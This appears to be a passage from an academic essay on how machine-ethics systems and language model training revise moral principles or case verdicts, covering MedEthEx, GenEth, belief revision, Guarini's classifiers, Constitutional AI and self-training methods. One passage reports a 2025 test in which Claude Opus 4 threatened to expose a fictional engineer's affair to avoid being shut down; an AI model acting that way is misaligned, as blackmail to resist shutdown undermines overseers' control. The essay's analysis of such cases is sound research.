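Weights can also change which set of verdicts has the lowest penalty for removal. If the ethicists supported the antibiotic verdict unanimously but the cancer and facial growth verdicts only by 3 to 2, the penalty would be 6.1 for removing the antibiotic verdict and 2.4 for removing both of the others. The system would then flag the two older verdicts instead of the new one.

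The answers in the Ethical Turing Test could serve as votes of this kind, except for the project ethicist's, which are not independent of the verdicts used to train GenEth.

A learner that uses weights looks for the principle that minimizes the sum of its complexity and the weights of the verdicts it fails to fit. It therefore has to give up the requirement that a principle be complete and consistent with every example. Inductive logic programs that tolerate noisy examples already work in a similar way, and the verdicts they fail to fit would be the candidates for review. These programs do better with many examples, but Anderson and Anderson chose inductive logic programming partly because they expected training examples to be scarce in ethics. With few verdicts, a learner can hardly distinguish an error from an exception.

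A single ethicist could state her confidence in each verdict, and the system could use it as a weight. The weights would be accurate only if she were right nine times out of ten when she said she was 90 per cent sure. Ethics has no list of correct answers to check this against, but asking her the same questions again would at least show which verdicts she holds less firmly.

### Making a new verdict pass a test

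The mechanisms so far apply to verdicts that the system has already accepted. A system could instead test a new verdict before accepting it. Logicians have studied this in the theory of *belief revision*, which describes how a rational person's beliefs should change in response to new information. In the standard version, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out in 1985, the person always accepts the new information, a requirement called *success*, and gives up older beliefs if they conflict with it. MedEthEx's learner treats verdicts in the same way.

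Sven Ove Hansson and others developed *non-prioritised* belief revision, which drops the requirement. Makinson's *screened revision* protects a core of beliefs from revision. A system for verdicts could adapt it as follows:

1. The ethicist chooses a core of commitments that she regards as firmer than any single new verdict.
2. The system checks whether a new verdict is consistent with the core.
3. If it is, the system accepts the verdict and revises the clauses as usual.
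4. If it isn't, the system leaves the clauses alone and returns the verdict to her.

In Makinson's version, the person rejects information that fails the test. Returning it for review is milder, because the ethicist can still decide that the core was wrong.

If the core contains dominance and the conviction that staff should try again when a misinformed refusal would be fatal, the antibiotic verdict fails the test and the winter vaccine verdict passes. If the core also included the claim that any harm justifies a second attempt, the winter vaccine verdict would fail too. If it included the whole learned principle, every verdict that conflicted with the principle would fail, and the system would revise in only one direction, the opposite of MedEthEx's.

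The order in which the ethicist enters her verdicts should not determine the core. If older verdicts had priority, an ethicist who entered the antibiotic verdict before the cancer verdict would see the cancer verdict returned, even though her views would be the same in either order. Hansson's *semi-revision* avoids this by adding new information on equal terms with the old, then removing whatever is needed to restore consistency, which may be the new information or something older. Applying this to verdicts requires a rule for choosing which to remove, such as the smallest set or the set with the lowest total weight.

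### Guarini's work on reclassifying cases

In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini (2006) studied how a machine might revise its classification of a case without using a principle. He was exploring a suggestion by the particularist Jonathan Dancy that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without moral rules. Guarini used a small network that classified actions as permissible or impermissible.

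*Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes how Guarini trained the network on 22 short cases about two people, Jack and Jill. For example, it was permissible for Jack to kill Jill if this saved innocent lives, but not if he did it to make a lot of money. Guarini then gave the network 38 further cases, and it classified them fairly well. However, it could acquire a bias towards men or women if the training cases did not show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same permissible and impermissible things.

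Guarini concluded that a network might be able to classify non-trivial cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was "more problematic". According to Wallach, the network couldn't derive a principle or give a rationale for its classifications. That matters for revision because people often reconsider a case by comparing it with a similar one and looking for a morally relevant difference. Guarini examined such comparisons and thought that at least some of this reflection requires explicit rules. He also argued that building a machine unable to question its training cases assumes that its designer chose them perfectly.

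A network of this kind can still change its answer as it receives more information. Guarini's later version, the Moral Case Classifier, receives a case one phrase at a time, first who acts, then what they do, then their motive or the consequences. He found that training worked much better if the network had to classify the case at each stage instead of only at the end. The network might first classify a killing as impermissible, then change its answer when it receives a phrase about saving lives. This is a response to missing information, which is different from doubting a verdict on a fully described case.

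The later network had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. To see how it represented them, Guarini treated the activity of its 24 internal units for each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. After a statistical transformation, permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the dimension of greatest variation. The network learned these similarities as a by-product of learning to classify, without being told which cases were similar.

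Guarini used the space to study an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, kidnappers connect you to a famous violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may also end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. The network learned to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing someone for the same reason as impermissible. Yet by one measure, one of the killing cases lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

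A system could flag for review any case classified differently from the cases nearest to it. Here it would flag a verdict that depends on the distinction between killing and allowing to die. Colombo thinks this kind of heuristic can misfire in controversial cases. Guarini, however, was trying to explain how people can see two cases as similar but classify them differently, and he took no position on abortion.

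The flag would also depend on how the system measured distance. A straight-line measure can place a case midway between two groups, while a measure that accounts for each group's spread can place it nearer to one. Guarini describes the analysis as preliminary. The network also could not give the person reviewing the case an argument. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, says that the network cannot represent or offer reasons on its own, although other processes could use its similarities to reason about cases.

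### Reviewing a flagged verdict

A flag is useful only if people then examine the verdict in a way that could show it to be right or wrong. The following procedure would separate the five causes of a conflict:

1. *Check the description.* A colleague who doesn't know the verdict rates the duties again. If the new ratings remove the conflict, the ethicist corrects the profile and keeps the verdict.
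2. *Judge again without the system's answer.* After some days, the ethicist judges the case again among several others, including some that the system did not flag. She doesn't know which cases are under review.
3. *Compare a near-identical case.* The ethicist judges a case that differs in one respect. If her verdict changes when only the patient's sex changes, she has probably found a bias.
4. *Ask for a distinguishing reason.* If she treats two similar cases differently, she says why, and then considers whether the reason would change her mind elsewhere.
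5. *Show the principle and its consequences.* Only now does she see the learned clauses and what would follow from changing them. In the winter vaccine case, she would learn that the simplest new principle also accepts a misinformed refusal of a vaccine against a severe disease.
6. *Record the outcome.* The file keeps the original verdict, the new one, the reasons and the change, if any, to the ratings, features, scale or clauses.

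The second step catches careless errors better than settled ones. Suppose 100 verdicts include ten mistakes, five of them slips and five from firm but mistaken convictions. When the ethicist judges the cases again, she repeats 81 of her 90 correct verdicts, reverses four of the five slips and repeats all five verdicts that came from mistaken convictions. Four of the 13 verdicts she reversed were wrong, as were six of the 87 she repeated. A reversal therefore raises the probability that the original verdict was wrong from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, while repetition lowers it only to about 7 per cent. Neither result is conclusive, and this step would not expose a mistaken conviction that came from a teacher or a religion. The later steps have a better chance of doing so.

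The procedure resembles a more general proposal by Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*. They adapt a control loop from computing in which a system monitors its own behaviour, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. In their version, people and the AI system run this loop together, using a shared store of moral principles, moral judgments and background theories. Either side can alert the other to an anomaly. Both then explain their view, check that the explanation worked and decide what to change. The system logs the changes and the reasoning behind them, and a person must give the final agreement.

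Jonker and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that helps someone negotiate fairly, where fairness might mean outcomes proportional to investment, equal outcomes, or larger shares for those in greater need. They hope such a system could reveal its users' moral blind spots. Unlike GenEth, their loop allows a judgment to change in response to any of the three kinds of knowledge.

Researchers have built some parts of this process, but much of it remains a proposal.

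| Part of the process | Status |
|---|---|
| Detecting opposite verdicts on identical profiles | Anderson and Anderson built this into GenEth and demonstrated it on examples. They report no test of whether it finds mistaken verdicts. |
| Comparing profiles duty by duty | Neither MedEthEx nor GenEth does this, though it needs only addition. |
| Trading simplicity against verdicts | Beisbart and colleagues and Freivogel ran simulations, using sentences with no moral content. |
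| Weighting clauses by majority | Anderson and Anderson made the suggestion but did not implement it in GenEth. |
| Testing verdicts before acceptance | Logicians have worked out the theory. MedEthEx and GenEth accept verdicts without such a test. |
| Classifying cases without principles | Guarini built and tested networks that do this. They do not revise the verdicts they learned from. |
| Repeating judgments | Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues measured how often survey participants changed their answers, but not whether the changes corrected mistakes. |
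| Joint review by people and a system | Jonker and colleagues describe a framework and a worked example, not a tested system. |

The six-step review as a whole is also only a proposal. A trial could include verdicts that ethicists had already agreed were mistakes, and measure how many the system flagged and how many the reviewers corrected. It would also need sound verdicts, to measure how often the review led ethicists to abandon them.

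### Risks of flagging verdicts

A system will often flag sound verdicts. Suppose it flags seven of the ten mistakes in the file of 100 verdicts, and one in ten of the 90 sound ones. Nine of its 16 flags are then false alarms, so a hospital that deleted every flagged verdict would lose more sound verdicts than mistaken ones.

Weighting verdicts by majority disadvantages an ethicist who is right when most of her colleagues are wrong. Her verdict would have little weight or, under the Andersons' rule about agreement, might not be recorded at all. The system should therefore keep dissenting verdicts and the reasons for them, and look for patterns. If the ethicist who disagreed with GenEth seven times gave more weight to patients' wishes each time, her answers would look more like a rival moral view than a series of mistakes.

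A review could also remove a genuine exception, such as the verdict on the unresponsive patient, which led the GenEth user to add a duty. The ethicist is therefore asked for a distinguishing reason before seeing the principle. But some people can recognise an important difference before they can explain it, so the lack of a reason should count against a verdict without being decisive. The ethicist could leave the conflict open and collect more cases, although a machine that had to act in the meantime would still need a provisional answer.

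Finally, ethicists may defer to the machine. People often accept automated advice without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Ethicists could find it especially hard to reject a flag from a system presented as representing expert consensus. Jonker and colleagues raise the related problem that people who rarely meet cases requiring moral reflection may become distracted or lose the motivation to reflect. Too many false alarms could also discourage reflection, because reviewers would learn to dismiss the flags.

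Deference would also corrupt the evidence for the principle, because the system would be learning from its own answers. If an ethicist withdraws a verdict because the system flagged it, the file fits the principle more closely than before, and the next conflicting verdict looks even more like an outlier. To prevent this, the hospital could test the principle only against verdicts that ethicists recorded before seeing any of the system's output. It could also compare how often ethicists reverse flagged and unflagged verdicts when re-judging them blind with how often they reverse them after seeing the flags. If many reversals happened only after the flag appeared, and the ethicists could give no reason for them beyond the system's answer, the hospital should restore the original verdicts.

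## Which side language model methods revise

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can produce moral principles and judgments about cases in ordinary language. The hospital could ask one when staff should accept a patient's refusal of treatment, then describe the woman with the infection and ask what they should do. The two replies might contradict each other, as the ethicist's rule and verdict did. The reply about the woman would be an *answer* rather than a verdict, because no expert made it. The way developers train the model determines whether a conflict changes the answer or the principle. In the best-known method that uses written principles, only the answer changes.

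### Fitting answers to a written text

Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, trains a language model on a list of principles, the constitution, which developers write beforehand and don't change during training. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. In a second phase, a model guided by the constitution chooses between pairs of answers, and the developers use its choices to reward the model in further training.

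Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, developed a version in which the principles can change from one use to the next. They train a model to reason about whatever principles it receives along with a question. It works in three stages:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It compares the draft with the principles and decides whether to keep or revise it.
3. It gives a final answer.

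If the hospital supplies the principle that staff should accept every informed refusal, and the model's draft recommends a second conversation with the woman, the comparison should expose the conflict and the final answer should tell staff to accept her refusal. No stage revises the principle to fit the draft. MedEthEx also revises only one side, but it revises the principle to fit judgments about cases.

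Bell and colleagues trained five models on 125 principles drawn from what people said they wanted from AI systems. The models first learned the format from worked examples, most of them written by a larger model. They then received rewards when a judge model preferred the revised answer to the draft. The researchers tested them on 16 principles not used in training. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained models' answers.

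| Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| The same model before this training, with the principles in its standing instructions | 82.5–94.7% |
| The same model before this training, with instructions to criticise and revise its draft | 66.8–86.9% |
| A model trained by Constitutional AI (one of the five models only) | About 77% |

The researchers also hired 162 people to check the judge. On a smaller set of comparisons, a majority preferred the trained model's answer 85 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for the judge. The judge may somewhat overrate the trained model, but people also saw an improvement.

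The improvement was in conformity to the principles. The judge chose the answer that followed them better, so a model that faithfully applied a bad principle would also have scored well. Bell and colleagues state that they were not trying to measure general human preferences.

The models did not always follow the principles they were given, however. When the researchers supplied a list of harmful ones, the models complied harmfully in less than half a per cent of cases, both before and after the new training. The safeguards from their original training evidently outweighed the list, rather like a protected core of commitments. These safeguards blocked the harmful principles but did not correct them, so the next user could supply the same list.

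Methods such as Grounded Constitutional AI, presented in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), work from cases to principles. They start with labels recording which of two answers people prefer, and the reasons people give, then derive principles that have to account for both.

Running the two kinds of method in sequence would not produce two-way revision. People's labels would shape the principles, and the principles would shape the model's answers, but no step would revise the labels, just as MedEthEx does not use its principle to revise the experts' verdicts.

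Bell and colleagues suggest that their method supports reflective equilibrium because people can rewrite the principles without retraining the model. This does make revision easier. The hospital could read the model's reasoning about the woman, find the principle that changed the draft, and amend it the same day. But someone would still have to suspect that the principle was at fault, and the researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

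### A proposal to make the text revisable

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that training already resembles wide reflective equilibrium, in which people test principles and judgments against each other and against background theories. Developers filter raw material into better judgments, look for principles that organise them, test the result with difficult prompts and adjust it. However, he finds that Constitutional AI has no way for a case to change the constitution. A model may interpret the text flexibly, much as a court interprets a constitution without amending it.

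He would have developers write and maintain a constitution in four phases:

1. They draft principles with the help of experts, the public and existing documents on ethics and law.
2. They test the draft on specific scenarios and ask a range of people how the AI system should behave in each.
3. They examine the principles and judgments in the light of moral theories, psychology, law and evidence about social effects.
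4. They resolve conflicts by revising the principles, the interpretation of the judgments or the way they apply the theories.

Brophy also proposes a coherence score. Software would look for contradictions among a model's moral judgments, its stated norms and wider ethical theories. If the contradictions persisted, a second mechanism would trigger a human-supervised review of the constitution. He did not build or test either mechanism, and he describes his more technical suggestions as preliminary.

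The score would detect a conflict without showing which side was mistaken. A persistent conflict is a reasonable trigger for a review, just as a run of similar verdicts counts against a principle more than a single odd one does. But a model can persistently break a sound principle. Brophy's example is a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. If the model did this in every test, the sensible response would be to retrain it and keep the rule against blackmail.

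The example also shows why a model's answers should not count as considered judgments. Brophy gives them that role when he discusses adversarial testing, but elsewhere he gives it to the examples and preferences that people supply. The second choice is better, because an answer counts against the principle that produced it only when a person reflects on the answer and finds it wrong. Brophy accepts something close to this when he says that the designers, not the model, do the genuine reflection.

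Brophy's comparison also leaves unsettled where the constitution belongs. He lists its early drafts among the considered judgments, its finished principles among the moral principles, and constitutions again among the background theories. As a background theory, a developer's list of principles would fail Daniels's independence constraint, because it cannot independently support itself. Brophy concedes that a constitution is a set of instructions from the designers and not an independently verified theory.

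He also classes MedEthEx with systems whose rules people write by hand, although the program learned its clauses from verdicts.

### Whether optimisation is reflective equilibrium

Training adjusts a model repeatedly until it scores well on some objective, and reflective equilibrium also proceeds by repeated adjustment. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, make this comparison but say that optimisation does not "fully constitute" reflective equilibrium. Their reason is that optimisation seeks the best solution to an objective somebody has already specified, whereas reflective equilibrium revises the principles and judgments themselves.

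Their subject is the conflict between the ethics of a profession and ethics in general. A model that advises on a legal matter, for example, may have to choose between keeping a client's secret and preventing harm to someone else. They propose to test it on a series of similar cases in which the threat gradually increases, to find the point at which it would break confidentiality. Developers who wanted it to do so at a lower level of threat could then train it with this reward:

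R<sub>total</sub> = αR<sub>prof</sub> − βD<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

Here R<sub>prof</sub> rewards the behaviour the developers want. The second term penalises the model's new pattern of behaviour, π, according to how far it has moved from the old one, π<sub>ref</sub>. The weights α and β set the balance between the reward and the penalty.

The penalty resembles faithfulness in Beisbart and colleagues' model, since both discourage departures from a starting point. But here only the language model's behaviour changes. The developers choose the threshold for breaking confidentiality before training, and no training result can show that they chose badly. Asscher and Musolesi accept that this choice is partly subjective.

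The warning fits this kind of training well, but not every optimisation. Beisbart and colleagues' model also maximises a formal score, yet it can give up either a principle or a verdict. An optimisation can therefore represent two-way revision if both principles and verdicts are free to vary.

### Models trained on their own output

Other researchers have asked whether a language model could remove its own inconsistencies. Betz and Richardson (2022) made an early attempt in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*. Betz had also worked on the formal model with Beisbart.

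They began with an explanation of why models contradict themselves. A model learns from many authors, and if its answer on each sentence follows the majority, the answers can conflict even when every author is consistent. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*. Three hypothetical ethicists can produce one about a patient who refuses treatment:

| | Staff should try again whenever a refusal rests on false information | This refusal rests on false information | Staff should try again with this patient |
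|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethicist 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Ethicist 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each ethicist's views are consistent, but most of the three accept the principle, most accept that it applies, and most reject the conclusion that follows. A model that had learned from them in this way could state the principle and then give an answer that contradicts it.

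To study the effect under controlled conditions, Betz and Richardson trained small models from scratch on texts by simulated authors, each with consistent views about how a set of items was ordered. The texts were in an artificial language that could express only such orderings. The researchers then measured how strongly each model's predictions favoured each sentence, and called this the model's degree of belief in the sentence.

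The models' beliefs roughly matched the proportion of authors who held them, and became inconsistent about as often and as badly as the majority views did. The researchers then prompted each model with a few sentences that it tended to treat as true, had it write out what followed, and trained it on the result. Over many rounds, this substantially reduced the inconsistencies and corrected the models' initial overconfidence, and their beliefs eventually settled. Models that started more coherent changed less.

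Betz and Richardson concluded that the models had gone through reflective equilibrium, which they defined thinly as step-by-step revision that makes beliefs fit together better and eventually settles. Their definition doesn't distinguish principles from judgments about cases, and the artificial language had no moral content. They left open whether models trained on ordinary language could improve themselves in the same way.

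Making the answers consistent also doesn't show who was right. In the ethicists' example, reversing any one of the majority's three answers removes the contradiction. Giving up the rule leads to ethicist 3's views, giving up the claim about false information leads to ethicist 2's, and changing the answer about the patient leads to ethicist 1's. The ethicists already disagreed about which of these sets of views was correct.

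In a 2023 follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, the same researchers reported that this kind of self-training also brought models' degrees of belief into line with the laws of probability. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models trained on ordinary text. They try to explain why some methods make such models more accurate without being given correct answers, sometimes matching the accuracy of models trained on correct answers.

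According to Qiu and colleagues, these methods search, exactly or approximately, for a set of answers that are easy to predict from one another. In their own version, a program picks one question at a time and draws a new answer to it, with probabilities that depend on all the other current answers. Any answer can change, and none has permanent priority. They link this to reflective equilibrium, though here too the method revises answers in light of other answers, with no separate principle to compare them with.

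Their theory also covers the case in which people have labelled some answers as correct. It looks for the set of answers with the highest value of

(share of labels matched) − √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where N is the number of labels, δ is a small permitted chance of error, and L is the length in bits of the shortest description of the answers under the model's initial expectations. One extra bit means that the model initially found the whole set half as probable.

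Under the formula, giving up a label can be the better choice. Matching one fewer label worsens the result by 1/N, while each extra bit worsens it by about 1/N divided by twice the square-root penalty. Giving up a label therefore improves the result if keeping it would add more bits than about twice that penalty. With 100 labels, a δ of 0.05 and a description of 50 bits, the penalty is about 0.73 and the limit is about 1.5 bits. In that case, giving up the label is better if keeping it would make the whole set of answers more than about 2.8 times less probable.

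If the labels were ethicists' verdicts, the pattern in the other answers could outweigh one verdict, and a system could then flag that verdict.

The danger lies in the model's initial expectations, which come from what people have written. Qiu and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case performance is best when those expectations closely match the source of the correct answers, and they describe their experiments as preliminary. In ethics, people disagree about the correct answers, and a model's expectations may reflect common opinion, including common prejudice. A model trained only on what Kant's contemporaries wrote would probably have assigned a low probability to equality between husbands and wives and rejected it.

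### Testing which side gives way

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested whether language models judge consistently when a prompt tells them to adopt a particular ethical stance. The researchers kept the stance fixed and made small changes to otherwise similar scenarios. The models' judgments were unstable and sometimes inconsistent with their earlier outputs.

This test of consistency doesn't show whether a model gives up a principle or a case judgment when the two conflict. To find that out, researchers could give a model a principle and a conflicting case judgment, ask it to resolve the conflict, and record which one it changes. The model should also be allowed to add an exception, question the description of the case or leave the conflict open, since people can do all of these. Researchers should vary the order of the two statements and the person credited with each, because a model might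 defer to whichever statement came last or to whoever sounded more authoritative.

Because of this instability, researchers need a comparison group. Suppose a model reverses 15 of 100 answers when asked the same questions again, and 40 when the questions come with a principle that contradicts its answers. Only the difference of 25 is evidence that the principle had an effect. The researchers would then have to check whether the additional reversals corrected mistakes, because a model trained to follow whatever principles it receives would also reverse correct answers.
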